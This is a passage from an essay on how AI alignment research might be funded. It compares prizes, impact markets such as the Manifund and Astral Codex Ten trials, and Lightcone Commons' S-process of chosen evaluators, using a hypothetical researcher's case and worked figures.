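But the Review is a weak test of whether delay improves judgement. The voters come from the same community that read the posts the first time, and a post that few people noticed is unlikely to be nominated. Voters in the first Review ranked the opening post of "Embedded Agency" near the top, but the AI Alignment Prize had already rewarded that series within a few months. Delay would be much more useful if it changed the ranking of less obvious posts. One could check this by comparing posts' early scores with the later votes,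 and then asking researchers which posts had changed their own plans. Even so, a year or two is short compared with the nine or more years that novel scientific papers can take to pull ahead in citations. Owen's memo can't be nominated at all, because he showed it to three groups but never posted it.

### Working first and being paid later

Dividing each programme's payments by its entries gives a rough idea of what an average entrant could expect, which is p × q × R in the formula:

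| Programme | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Purchase, first round | 8 | 2 | $1,000 | $125 |
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ELK prizes | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | About $1,390 |

At $60,000 a year, $2,000 pays for about twelve days. One reader who never entered the AI Alignment Prize said he would have needed about a month to produce an entry he expected to win. Strong researchers could expect more than the average, but none of these programmes could have paid for Owen's year. *Impact Markets*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that simple retroactive funding at best "encourages a few marginal people to do cheap things they might have done anyway". That seems a little harsh on the learning-theoretic essay, but fair about what these sums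 could pay for.

Larger payments wouldn't give researchers a reliable income. Even with $600,000 on offer, Owen has a 90 percent chance of receiving nothing for his first year, and a 73 percent chance of still having received nothing after three. Few people can live like that, and those who can are not necessarily the best at alignment theory. Investors could advance him the money in return for a share of any payment, but they would then have to judge his proposal. A funder could also cover his costs at the start and add a bonus later, but it too would have to decide whether to support him before seeing the finished work.

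The organiser who had argued for impact purchases changed her mind, partly because readers persuaded her that living from one payment to the next would be stressful and encourage short-term thinking, much as "publish or perish" does in universities. She decided she wanted funders to pay a salary to people with a good record and let them choose their own work.

OscarD offers two reasons why waiting may suit AI safety donors in particular. Their investments could more than double before a prize falls due, and by then advanced AI might do much of the judging. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Owen has to pay rent while he works. If a donor's $150,000 grows to $300,000 in that time but Owen borrows at a similar rate, he will want a prize about twice as large, so she saves little or nothing. AI judging could matter more, because it would raise q. But an AI system that could reliably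 judge conceptual alignment research would already solve much of the problem of evaluating it, and a funder could use the same system on proposals.

In July 2026, OscarD proposed annual prizes for the best alignment papers. A commenter liked the idea of a "Nobel prize for AI safety", with a trusted panel choosing each year's best work. The commenter had become less keen on essay prizes, though, and thought people overrated a big pot of money compared with finding good entrants and giving them fast feedback. OscarD also praised a recent competition that offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model the organisers had tampered with. Such entries are easy to judge because a solver either finds the trigger or doesn't, but few questions in agent foundations have answers that are so easy to check.

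Contests pose an additional problem for diagnostic research, because people usually enter them with something they have built. Competition also gives entrants a reason to keep failed approaches to themselves, so rivals may waste months repeating them. OscarD suggests smaller awards for promising failures if entrants share them. ARC's rules similarly let an entrant win money by describing a whole class of methods and giving a new counterexample that ruled it out.

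In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that challenged its own assumptions about AI. One of the two first prizes of $50,000 went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence that an AI system's abilities would suddenly outrun its alignment. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose forecasting tournament it considered the best recent challenge to its views. This payment, like the reward for MIRI's early writing, was for work already done, though in December 2022 Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research.

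Both funders had asked to be proved wrong about something specific, and both understood it well enough to recognise a good objection. If the groups behind the plan in Owen's memo offered $50,000 for the best argument against it, he would have a decent chance of winning. But those groups would also be the judges, and to pay him they would have to admit that they had been following a bad plan.

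## Impact markets

Owen can't live for years on the chance of an award, but someone with more money could take that chance for him. In an impact market, an investor pays for the work now and receives a share of any award a funder later makes for it. The share is usually an impact certificate, like those in the Impact Purchase, except that the investor buys it before the work exists. *Toward Impact Markets*, an early design for such a market, explains that investors are needed because the funders who buy certificates at the end usually want work with little remaining risk of failure, and many people can't get that far without money.

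### What the investor needs

Owen's year costs $60,000 and has a 20 percent chance of producing something useful. If an investor covers the whole cost in return for a 40 percent share, the award at which she breaks even on average is

$60,000 / (0.2 × 0.4) = $750,000

If she takes a 100 percent share, $300,000 is enough. Both figures double if the payer recognises only half the successes, and neither accounts for the time she waits to be paid. If she could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, the $750,000 becomes about $910,000 after two years and nearly $1.8 million after nine, which is how long a novel paper's value may take to become clear.

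The investor's great advantage over Owen is that she can back other people too. If she funds twenty independent projects like his, there is only a 1 percent chance that none succeeds. Even if the payer misses half the successes, the investor has a 12 percent chance of receiving nothing, compared with 90 percent for Owen in his first year.

She can also profit from knowing more than the payer. Suppose the award is $300,000 and she owns all of it. If she picks projects like Owen's at random, she breaks even on average. If she has studied the safety plan and correctly puts his chance of success at 40 percent, she can expect $120,000 back on her $60,000. A large foundation can't examine hundreds of small projects, but a market could, in theory, attract specialists who each understand a few of them and pay them to tell Owen from the impostor.

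However, the investor has to predict the payer's opinion as well as the quality of the work. If she is certain that Owen is right but doubts that any funder will ever realise it, she should not invest. The size of her share also affects what Owen works on. If he sells his whole stake, he is in effect on a flat salary, which suits work that nobody can measure. If he keeps 60 percent, he has a strong reason to spend the year on whatever the payer will find easiest to recognise.

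### The forecasting trial of 2023

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets ran a small trial in 2023. They promised to spend at least $20,000 on certificates from projects related to forecasting, a field Alexander felt able to judge. According to the blog's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, investors funded 18 projects, and about six months later five judges valued each one. The organisers offered to buy each project's certificates at the median valuation.

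At those prices, only one project made a profit for its investors. The organisers then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, which brought the number of profitable projects to three. Investors had put in $33,220. The organisers paid about $31,000, some of it to founders who had kept shares in their own projects.

The one clear winner was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Its teacher, Max Morawski, expected about ten students and got 60. An investor had bought the whole project for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. Morawski had no shares left, so he got none of the gain. Alexander offered to look into covering some of his other expenses.

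Alexander valued the course at $100,000 by guessing how many students would stay committed and how much good they would do. He distrusted the figure, partly because this method makes teaching look better than every other kind of project. One reader found it almost a parody that a panel of rationalists had judged the teaching of rationalism so valuable without looking at final outcomes. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that 60 students for a year was far more than he would have expected, and that a quick trial couldn't wait for them to graduate and have careers.

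Devansh Mehta did worse from being judged early, while he was still building an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors who backed Timaeus, thought Mehta's project was worth $50,000. The other four judges gave much lower figures, and the median was $1,000. If the organisers had averaged the figures, as Open Philanthropy's committee did for MIRI, Abramovitch's valuation alone would have made the price at least $10,000. Using the median protects the buyer when one judge overvalues a project, but it works badly for projects whose value only one judge in five can recognise.

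Alexander felt that he had failed Mehta, because he had hoped certificates would let him reward good work after the fact, but he was making predictions again. He therefore offered Mehta and Mehta's main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and a later sale at whatever Alexander then thought the project was worth, from $0 to $10,000. This seems a sensible offer for anyone whose work matures slowly, although someone still has to fund the extra years.

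The project that most resembled academic research did moderately badly, returning $2,000 of its investors' $3,000. David Rhys-Bernard used 25,000 forecasts to study how well people predict the long-run effects of experiments. He found that forecasters strongly overestimate how closely short-run results are related to long-run ones, which is probably a concern for anyone who buys certificates after six months.

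Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, mainly because he disagreed with what investors had chosen. The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidising bets on the prediction market Polymarket, and the judges had trouble seeing the point of the subsidy. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built from forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000.

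Austin Chen, who ran the trial with Alexander and later left Manifold to work on Manifund, rated it a little more generously, at 6 out of 10. He pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that a relative of the founder had supplied 93 percent of the Polymarket money, so the choice revealed little about investors in general. But he moved towards thinking that a small team that selects carefully may do better than a market for early-stage projects.

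One reader suggested that the judges publish a first impression of each project before anyone invested, which would have kept investors from backing projects the judges didn't want. Alexander replied that a market was supposed to save grant-makers' time, and that writing comments on 500 applications would take longer than judging them as usual. He expected the problem to shrink once there were many buyers with different tastes. It probably would, but few funders pay for alignment theory in any form.

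### The market of 2024

The second trial had more projects and much richer payers. Alexander had received 351 proposals for his 2024 grants and funded 34 directly. He explained in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) that he had passed over several AI alignment proposals because he couldn't fully evaluate them. Applicants he turned down could offer shares to investors instead. The market opened with 44 projects and soon had more than 50.

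Manifund named five possible funders. Two, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supported work on AI safety. The others were Alexander's next round of grants, a fund for animal welfare and a fund for building the effective altruism community. Together the five gave roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. None had promised a particular sum, and Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* said only that the funders had "expressed interest" in giving prizes.

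Anyone could invest, but investors received their profits as charitable dollars, which they could give to other projects but not withdraw. This avoided the legal trouble of running something like a stock exchange. It also meant that successful investors would control larger charitable budgets, much like regrantors who had earned the money by choosing well.

The payers were supposed to start from the grant they would have made in advance and divide it by the project's chance of success. If the Long-Term Future Fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50 percent chance of going well, it would pay $40,000 once the conference had gone well. For Owen, the rule gives $60,000 / 0.2 = $300,000, which is the break-even award for an investor who owns everything. But the payer has to use the chance of success as it looked at the start. Success tends to look more likely once it has happened.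 If the payer now thinks Owen always had a 50 percent chance, it will offer $120,000, and an investor who expects that won't invest.

The rule is also unclear for projects that a payer would have refused to fund. One commenter imagined a project that costs $10 and has a 1 percent chance of producing $100 of value. A funder would turn it down because it is worth $1 on average. If an investor with better information backs it and it succeeds, one answer is that the funder should pay the full $100. But the rule starts from a grant, and the funder would not have made one. Someone from Manifund replied that each payer would have to decide such cases for itself. Owen's project is one of those cases, since the funder's estimate for it was below the cutoff.

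The same commenter worried about who would keep the benefit of cheap, valuable projects. If a project costs $1 and does $10 of good, a grant-maker who funds it upfront pays $1 and has $9 left for other work. If the grant-maker instead pays the full value afterwards, the investor gets the $9. Defenders replied that in this round Alexander had already had the chance to fund the obvious bargains. That is a fair answer for 2024, but it also means investors were choosing from projects he had already turned down or been unable to judge, an effect Manifund noticed too.

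| | 2023 mini-grants | 2024 market |
|---|---|---|
| Projects investors funded | 18 | 12 |
| Money invested | $33,220 | About $50,000 |
| Planned wait before payment | About six months | About a year |
| How payers would judge | Median of five judges | Each payer's usual grant, divided by the chance of success |
| Paid for certificates | About $31,000 | Unclear |

Even the $50,000 took some effort to raise. Halfway through, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, plus another $5,000 to one especially thoughtful volunteer, for a total of about $17,000. The volunteers mostly enjoyed it and wrote useful comments, but most projects needed more than $500, and some volunteers found the system of valuations, auctions and shares extremely confusing. The 12 projects together raised less than Owen needs for a year.

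Several of the 12 had some connection with AI safety. According to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, they included the first year of a group called AI Safety Tokyo, a video series on important causes such as AI risk, and a plan to hand out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in Bangalore. Alexander had rejected the last one because people had been angry when someone else spent charitable money on printing fan fiction. He thought he might buy the certificate later without looking crazy if someone showed that the handout had worked. A funder who trusts Owen but has to answer to a sceptical board could use a certificate in the same way. But these three projects involved building a community or explaining ideas, not alignment research.

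### Whether the 2024 payers paid

Payment was due in 2025, but in the middle of that year Alexander was still asking readers how to handle the certificates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he wrote that judging finished projects by the same standards as new proposals now seemed "meaningless/underspecified", because he would have to take the finished projects' records into account. He could ask his evaluators what they thought the results were worth. Or he could try to trick them into thinking that a finished project was a new proposal, which would be closer to what he had promised, but he couldn't see how to do it.

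Traders on Manifold bet on which certificates the payers would buy at a profit to investors. The market, *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*, would resolve once all the major funds had announced their decisions, and it was still open in September 2025. Some payments may have happened later or without an announcement. But at least one of the five payers hadn't worked out its method a year after investors put their money in, and another, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since announced its closure.

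Alexander had warned investors about much of this, saying that he might stop making grants, the other funders might have less money, or new applicants might be better. The last risk was real, because his next round funded 42 of 654 applications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Since the sums were small and already set aside for charity, a late payment did little harm. But an investor asked to put $60,000 into Owen would have to account for the chance that the payer never pays. If she put that chance at 50 percent, the award at which her 40 percent share breaks even would rise from $750,000 to $1.5 million.

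### Paying on a large scale

Optimism, a network built on top of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made large retroactive payments for software, education and other work that helped its users and developers. In its third round, which ended in January 2024, it gave 30 million of its own tokens, then worth roughly $100 million, to 501 projects. Voters chosen by the network decided how to divide the tokens.

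Optimism mostly pays people directly, without investors, so it tests only the payer's half of an impact market. It also has an unusually good reason to pay, because it benefits when its network grows. But voters can't study hundreds of projects closely, and in the next round Optimism asked them to vote on measures of impact instead, such as how many transactions a project had generated. It then paid software projects according to the chosen measures. Owen would receive nothing under this method, though it is a reasonable way to divide millions of dollars among hundreds of applications.

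Social impact bonds have a similar limitation. Under these contracts, governments and foundations repay investors if a social programme reaches an agreed target, so the parties must choose a measurable outcome beforehand. A funder could offer Owen such a contract, promising to pay if two of the three research groups drop their plan within two years. But the groups might drop it for other reasons, or keep following it after he has shown that it can't work.

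### Investors don't share the harm

Impact markets could also encourage dangerous projects. Suppose a project has a 70 percent chance of doing $1 million of good and a 30 percent chance of doing $5 million of harm. On average it does $800,000 of net harm, so a careful funder would refuse it. But a certificate can't be worth less than zero. An investor who owns the whole certificate and expects to be paid the full value of a success would expect an average payment of $700,000. If the project costs $60,000, her expected profit is $640,000.

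Many AI safety projects could do harm. MIRI feared that a better theory of reasoning might help people build dangerous systems sooner, and warning politicians about AI could make them more eager to win a race. People disagree about how likely such harms are, so a project that ninety-nine investors consider reckless can go ahead because the hundredth is optimistic. Certificates reward that investor if the project goes well. Ordinary grant-makers don't pay for the harm they cause either, but they don't usually profit from a lucky gamble.

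The most direct remedy is for payers to refuse to pay for any project that was a bad bet when it started, however well it went. An investor in the example would then expect no payment. Every payer has to follow this rule, because one who looks only at results can restore the incentive. Somebody also has to work out what a sensible person would have believed years earlier, and a good result will make the risks seem smaller than they were.

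Evaluators can also count a project's total effect instead of a single chosen success. That lowers the price of work that both helps and harms, but it can't push the price below zero. Investors could put down a deposit that they lose if the project does harm. This would work for modest damage but not for the disasters that AI safety researchers worry about most, because no deposit could cover them and there might be nobody alive to collect it.

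A market could screen projects before listing them. This would probably catch the obviously reckless ones, but a reviewer would need to understand a theory of agency, for example, to notice that publishing it was dangerous, and people who can do that are already scarce. Paying profits only in charitable dollars helps a little by keeping out people who want to get rich, but it wouldn't deter optimists who sincerely believe in a dangerous project, because they would still want a bigger budget.

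The 2024 market gave people little reason to gamble, because it had only $50,000 invested and the payers hadn't settled how to judge projects. Larger sums would increase both the danger of harmful bets and the benefits that supporters hope for. Anyone who wants to run a large market therefore needs a rule about harmful bets before the money arrives. The 2024 payers struggled to apply even their rule about successful bets.

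### Manifund's view in 2026

Manifund set out to create impact markets but has become less excited about running them. At a 2026 conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, it offered a session on what should come next for impact markets, but nobody signed up.

Manifund had hoped to prove the value of impact markets through small trials, but it now thinks they aren't worth the complication at small scale. Few people can pick good early projects, and arranging a deal between a founder, an investor and a final buyer takes a lot of time. Its other experiments support this conclusion. The Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects that helped Manifold, and judges made offers every month. Manifund reported that the judges took part less each month because evaluating was slow and not much fun. The best projects hadn't received any money from investors beforehand, so a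 plain prize would have worked just as well.

Manifund also thinks that ordinary companies can provide much of the benefit of impact markets. A safety group could set itself up as a company, and small charitable funders could buy shares in it. If the work proved valuable, a large funder could pay the company a prize, or invest at a higher price and let the early shareholders sell. Founders and investors already understand shares, and courts know how to settle disputes about them.

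This could suit a team that expects to produce useful work for several years. It doesn't suit Owen very well, because he would have to found a company to write a memo. His investors might also want him to find customers, and few organisations will pay for criticism of their own plans. Founding a company would settle who owns the award, but the harder problem is that a large funder would still have to decide that the memo deserved a prize.

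Manifund still calls impact markets the best system it knows for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, because markets already coordinate enormous sums and many thousands of people in the technology industry. The comparison seems too hopeful. Technology investors eventually learn from customers' spending whether they were right, but a market in AI safety would depend on the opinions of a few funders, however much money it handled.

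For now, Manifund plans to run demonstrations with pretend money, estimating what past work was worth and publishing its reasoning. It hopes to persuade donors that its estimates are better than anyone else's, and may begin by comparing funds instead of individual charities. It also thinks language models could make unusual assets cheaper to price. The estimates will be useful if they measure what the work achieved, but if they count later donations, as Manifund's figure for Timaeus did, investors will back whatever they expect Coefficient Giving to fund next.

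### Conceptual work was hardly tested

Of these rounds, the closest to conceptual research was an experiment with Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI. Manifund invited the essayists to sell shares in their possible prizes. Most declined, including all the eventual winners, and only five essays received certificates. Manifund rated the attempt 2 out of 10, noting the basic problem that investors could only come in after the essays were written. Selling shares at that stage gives an essayist cash in exchange for a chance at a prize, but it doesn't fund a year of thinking beforehand.

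The 2024 market had a better opportunity to fund research that is hard to judge, because Alexander had just turned away several alignment proposals that he couldn't evaluate. An investor who understood one of them could have funded it and tried to convince the payers of its value later. But Alexander suggested that those applicants try a grant programme at OpenAI, and the safety projects known to have raised enough money were for outreach and community-building.

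Alexander did fund some conceptual work through his ordinary grants, including a workshop on conceptual boundaries in AI safety. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he could report only that the workshop had taken place and produced a write-up. He was unsure about his science grants in general, because many had led to papers but he found it hard to tell whether anything useful had changed. He had the same trouble with a survey about medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, even though he knew exactly what the project had produced. If a payer still can't value a published survey after a year or more, an investor has little reason to expect a good price for Owen's memo.

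A fair test would need a payer who commits money to conceptual work in advance, defines success and agrees to wait several years. It would also need enough investment to back more than one or two people. Funding twenty researchers like Owen for a year would cost $1.2 million, about 24 times what investors put into the 2024 market.

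## Funding by chosen evaluators: the S-process and Lightcone Commons

A funder who can't judge Owen's memo can leave the decision to people who can. Regranting does this by giving one expert a budget. In the S-process, several evaluators say how they would spend the money, each funder decides how far to trust each evaluator, and software turns these judgements into grants. The process began at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which offers a version of the S-process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year.

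Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Lightspeed Grants programme had already used the software to distribute more than $100 million. Lightcone ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023, again mostly with Tallinn's money. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone chose about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and networks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported some theory, including the learning-theoretic agenda.

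### How the software divides the money

Each evaluator starts by estimating how much good another dollar would do at each project, and how quickly that value falls as the project receives more. Suppose an evaluator, Alice, has $200,000 to divide between two projects. She thinks the first dollar for project A is worth 10, and that the value drops by 1 with every $20,000 the project receives. For project B, the value starts at 6 and drops by 1 with every $40,000.

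The software gives A the first $80,000, because up to that point a dollar does more good there than at B. After that, another dollar is worth 6 at either project, so the software divides the rest to keep the two values equal. A ends up with $120,000 and B with $80,000, and the next dollar would be worth 4 at either.

An ordinary score out of ten leaves out how much money a project can use. Owen's project might deserve a high value for the first $60,000 and almost none after that, since he only needs to cover a year's costs.

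At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators called recommenders see a simulation of the grants that would result from their answers. They vote on which disagreements to discuss first, and can revise their answers until the end of the last meeting. Funders rate the recommenders much as the recommenders rate projects, by stating how much they value letting each one direct another dollar. In one round, the fund expected to distribute $21.29 million, including grants recommended by Lightspeed, and the funders could also adjust the final amounts.

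Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) uses a funding order to describe the same idea. An evaluator would fund her favourite project until extra money there did only as much good as it would at her second choice. She would then fund both until extra money at either did only as much good as it would at her third, and so on until the money ran out. A funder's order can include evaluators, projects, or both.

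### Splitting the bill

Investors like to invest early because they get a larger share of the company. Lightcone Commons points out that donors would rather give last, since every dollar someone else gives to a project is a dollar they can spend elsewhere. Its remedy is a rule that funders who want the same thing share the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

Suppose one funder has $3 million to give in the round and wants to give a project up to $100,000. Another has $1 million and wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. Only the second funder wants to give more, so he pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Each pays $75,000 in total, although the first has three times as much to give.

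An evaluator who is alone in supporting a project therefore pays for it in full, so Owen's only supporter would get no help with the cost. But she would save money on projects that others also like. Suppose she directs $1 million, and her favourites include $800,000 worth of projects that many other people also want to fund. Paying for these alone would leave her $200,000. If others cover three quarters of the cost, she pays $200,000 and has $800,000 left for projects that only she believes in. For this reason, Habryka advises evaluators to list projects whose total cost is considerably more than their expected budgets.

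The rule also gives her an incentive to leave the popular projects off her list entirely, because other people will then pay for them and she will save another $200,000. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times, acknowledges in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system to some extent, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. On Lightcone Commons, funders and other evaluators can see each evaluator's funding order by default, so they would probably notice a list made up entirely of odd projects. They would be less likely to notice an evaluator who moved popular projects a few places down.

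### One convinced evaluator

If five judges score a project 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, its average is 3.4, so it loses to a project that all five rated 5, even if only the judge who gave the 9 understood it. In the S-process, that judge can rank the project first and fund it from the money she directs, and in Lightcone Commons the other four cannot veto it.

Owen's case works the same way. If four generalists rate his project at 12 and one specialist rates it at 16, the average is 12.8, which is below the cutoff of 14. If the specialist decides alone, Owen gets his grant as long as she still has money left when she reaches projects rated 16. Open Philanthropy's committee for MIRI also let a single enthusiast raise a grant, but it gave every member's proposal the same weight. A funder on Lightcone Commons can give the specialist more to spend than the others.

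The impostor benefits too. Suppose each evaluator has a 20 percent chance of seeing that Owen is right and a 5 percent chance of falling for the impostor, and that they judge independently:

| Number of evaluators | Chance that at least one backs Owen | Chance that at least one backs the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 7 | 79% | 30% |
| 18 | 98% | 60% |

Adding evaluators makes it much more likely that somebody will recognise good work, but it also makes the process worse at telling good work from bad. The percentages are invented, and they ignore discussion among the evaluators. Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to debate each other and lets funders read or watch the debates. If six evaluators explain what is wrong with the impostor's memo, the seventh may change her mind, or her funders may stop relying on her. But six evaluators who haven't understood Owen's memo may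 also talk the seventh out of backing him.

The lack of a veto is more dangerous when a project could do harm. As in an impact market, the most optimistic person can decide for everyone, although an evaluator doesn't profit if a reckless project happens to turn out well. Habryka can refuse to process a grant through Lightcone's charity or company, but the funder can still pay the grantee directly.

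Others worry about how quickly money may flow through networks like this. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, felt that the freewheeling regranting of 2022 might be back, and asked how Lightcone Commons could make it go better this time. In a comment, he said he wanted a way to report problems that accounted for their effects on the whole community, but didn't know how to keep it from discouraging people. Austin Chen, who helped run the impact-market trials, suggested an "AI safety court" to judge allegations. A court might catch dishonest applicants, but it would help much less with an honest researcher whose theory is dangerous to publish.

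However, Lightcone Commons could make confidential research easier to fund. Evaluators can restrict who sees their assessments, and Habryka expects them to do so when the assessments contain sensitive information. An evaluator could therefore vouch for confidential research to several funders at once, much as Hoskin wanted large donors to vouch for MIRI's.

### Getting money before the round ends

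A round takes months and some applicants can't wait, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives selected people budgets for speculation grants, which they can make before the recommenders have finished. These grants also act as a filter, because an application without one normally isn't considered on the same terms as the rest. A recommender can still add it to the round by agreeing to evaluate it.

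Lightcone Commons drops the filter and calls its version direct grants. Suppose Owen applies for $60,000 and a direct grantor gives him $10,000 within two weeks, enough for two months of work. If the next round awards him $60,000, $10,000 of it goes back into the grantor's budget and he receives the other $50,000. If the round awards him nothing, he keeps the first $10,000, and the grantor has that much less to give to other people.

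A direct grant gives the researcher money from the start and leaves the grantor with the risk, whereas a prize leaves the risk with the researcher until the work is finished. The evaluators who decide on repayment see the same proposal a few months later, perhaps with some early progress, rather than a finished result, so waiting gives them little new evidence about whether Owen is right.

The grantor also can't get back more than the original grant, so how much she can give over time depends on how often the judges in the next round agree with her. Starting with $100,000 and regranting whatever is repaid, she can give away $500,000 in total if she gets back 80 percent of what she gives, but only $125,000 if she gets back 20 percent. Like an investor in an impact market, she has a reason to choose projects that later judges will like, and grantors who back illegible work may be the first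 to run out of money.

Habryka encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose grants later look very valuable, and to repay part of the cost of grants that nearly made the cut. This would help, although somebody still has to recognise the value. A grantor who believes in Owen needs only one evaluator to agree with her, so she can also improve her odds by finding out whether any of them is likely to.

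One reader complained that applicants might wait two to five months for a decision. Habryka replied that the average would be closer to two months after the first round. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and reach decisions in two to three weeks on average. Faster decisions would help Owen pay his rent but leave less time for anyone to read his memo.

### The first round

At the launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Funders could still withdraw, but he listed these tentative amounts:

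| Funder | Tentative amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5 million together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| ARM Fund | About $2 million |
| Two other individuals | About $300,000 together |

These add up to about $24.3 million, with more than 60 percent to come from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Moskovitz is a founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Much of the new platform's money therefore came from people who already paid for a lot of AI safety research. If Moskovitz had withdrawn and the anonymous donors had given only their minimum, the others would have fallen about $700,000 short of Tallinn's condition. The Long-Term Future Fund could give only what it had left, because it was closing.

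Habryka named seven evaluators for the round, including himself, Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky and Soares. The others were Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand, and Caleb Parikh, who headed the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund. Applications closed on 23 August, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on the round.

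For people like Owen, the total spent matters less than how many grants depended on a single evaluator, and how many of those went to conceptual or diagnostic research. If the round spent its planned $20 million on projects that every evaluator liked, the S-process made giving more convenient but did little for research that few people can judge.

### Nine minutes per application

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round gave recommenders over 200 applications, even after excluding those without an initial endorsement. According to Mowshowitz, recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on the whole process. That allows at most nine minutes per application, if they spend no time in meetings. Mowshowitz has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times as long, but even 90 hours would allow only 27 minutes each. He still felt badly short of time, partly because recommenders had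 to return to every application more than once, and he thought the process was clearly breaking down.

It helped that he had assessed many of the applicants before. A recommender can update his opinion of a group he knows in nine minutes, but he might need a day to understand a stranger's theory. Familiar names can therefore do well even if nobody means to favour them. Mowshowitz expects that new donors left to themselves will put a lot of money into "legible, safe choices" and miss small or strange opportunities. A recommender with too many applications could easily do the same.

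Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field, and Mowshowitz plans by default to leave out projects outside his main interests. Habryka tells evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work when they start and 20 to 30 hours in each round. An evaluator who spent 25 hours on 30 applications would have 50 minutes for each. That is enough time to read twelve pages carefully, but probably not enough to decide whether the author or the plan's supporters are right.

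The drawback is that an application may fall outside everyone's field. Habryka wants to attract thousands of applications, so staff at Lightcone Commons read each one first. They give it several ratings from one to five stars, subject labels, and a score from Pangram, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text. A reader asked whether the staff's own views about what is valuable would end up determining who gets money. A screener who doesn't know the safety plan could easily give Owen two stars, and an evaluator who starts with the five-star applications might never reach his.

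Owen might do better to write directly to an evaluator, since evaluators can recommend anyone, including people who haven't applied. But a busy evaluator is more likely to answer someone she has heard of, so connections would still help him.

### Paying evaluators a percentage

Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money funders send through them, and the platform charges another 3 percent. On $20 million, that comes to $400,000 for the evaluators and $600,000 for Lightcone Commons. If all the money went through the seven named evaluators, they would earn about $57,000 each on average. They probably earn less, because funders can choose projects themselves, use their own staff as evaluators and waive the fee, or qualify for lower fees by giving a lot.

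In the forum thread *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, someone involved reports that Lightspeed Grants paid five evaluators a fixed $20,000 each. An evaluator who is paid 2 percent of the money they direct has to direct $1 million to earn the same.

She receives 2 percent whichever projects she recommends, so the percentage doesn't reward her for choosing Ruth over Owen. But it gives her a reason to attract as much money as possible. Once she has funded her best ideas, she ought to tell funders that their next dollar would do more good with someone else, even though she loses two cents for every dollar they then give elsewhere. She also earns $20,000 for directing $1 million whether she recommends four grants of $250,000 or twenty of $50,000. The twenty small grants are likely to take far more work, and conceptual researchers usually ask for small grants.

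She may also start to prefer projects that impress funders. To a donor who spends an evening reading her list, choosing a well-known laboratory looks sensible, but choosing Owen's memo needs explaining. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a fixed payment would be safer, because the money she attracts is easy to measure and the quality of her judgement isn't.

A percentage does give evaluators a reason to explain their choices and answer criticism, because their pay depends on funders' trust. An evaluator on a fixed fee could do very little after signing up. Lightcone Commons doesn't expect the fees to match industry salaries, so they may also be too small to influence people who already have other careers. Mowshowitz seems more worried about the influence evaluators have than about their pay. He finds it strange that a task meant to take 30 hours can involve as much money as a person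 earns in a lifetime, and he reminds himself that people trust him with it because he concentrates on understanding things.

### Deciding whom to trust

A funder who relies on evaluators no longer has to understand Owen's work, but she has to choose the evaluators. Habryka estimates how long this should take:

| What the funder does | Suggested time |
|---|---|
| Brings an evaluator she already trusts | 2 to 3 hours |
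| Chooses among the platform's evaluators | About 10 hours |
| Chooses projects herself | About 50 hours |

Ten hours of reading may show a funder which evaluators reason carefully and admit mistakes, but it is hardly enough to learn which of them is right about alignment theory. Many funders will probably choose people whose writing they already know, so an unknown specialist could understand Owen's memo perfectly and have no money to give him. Habryka expects funders to send less money through evaluators who use pseudonyms, because it is hard to learn about them elsewhere.

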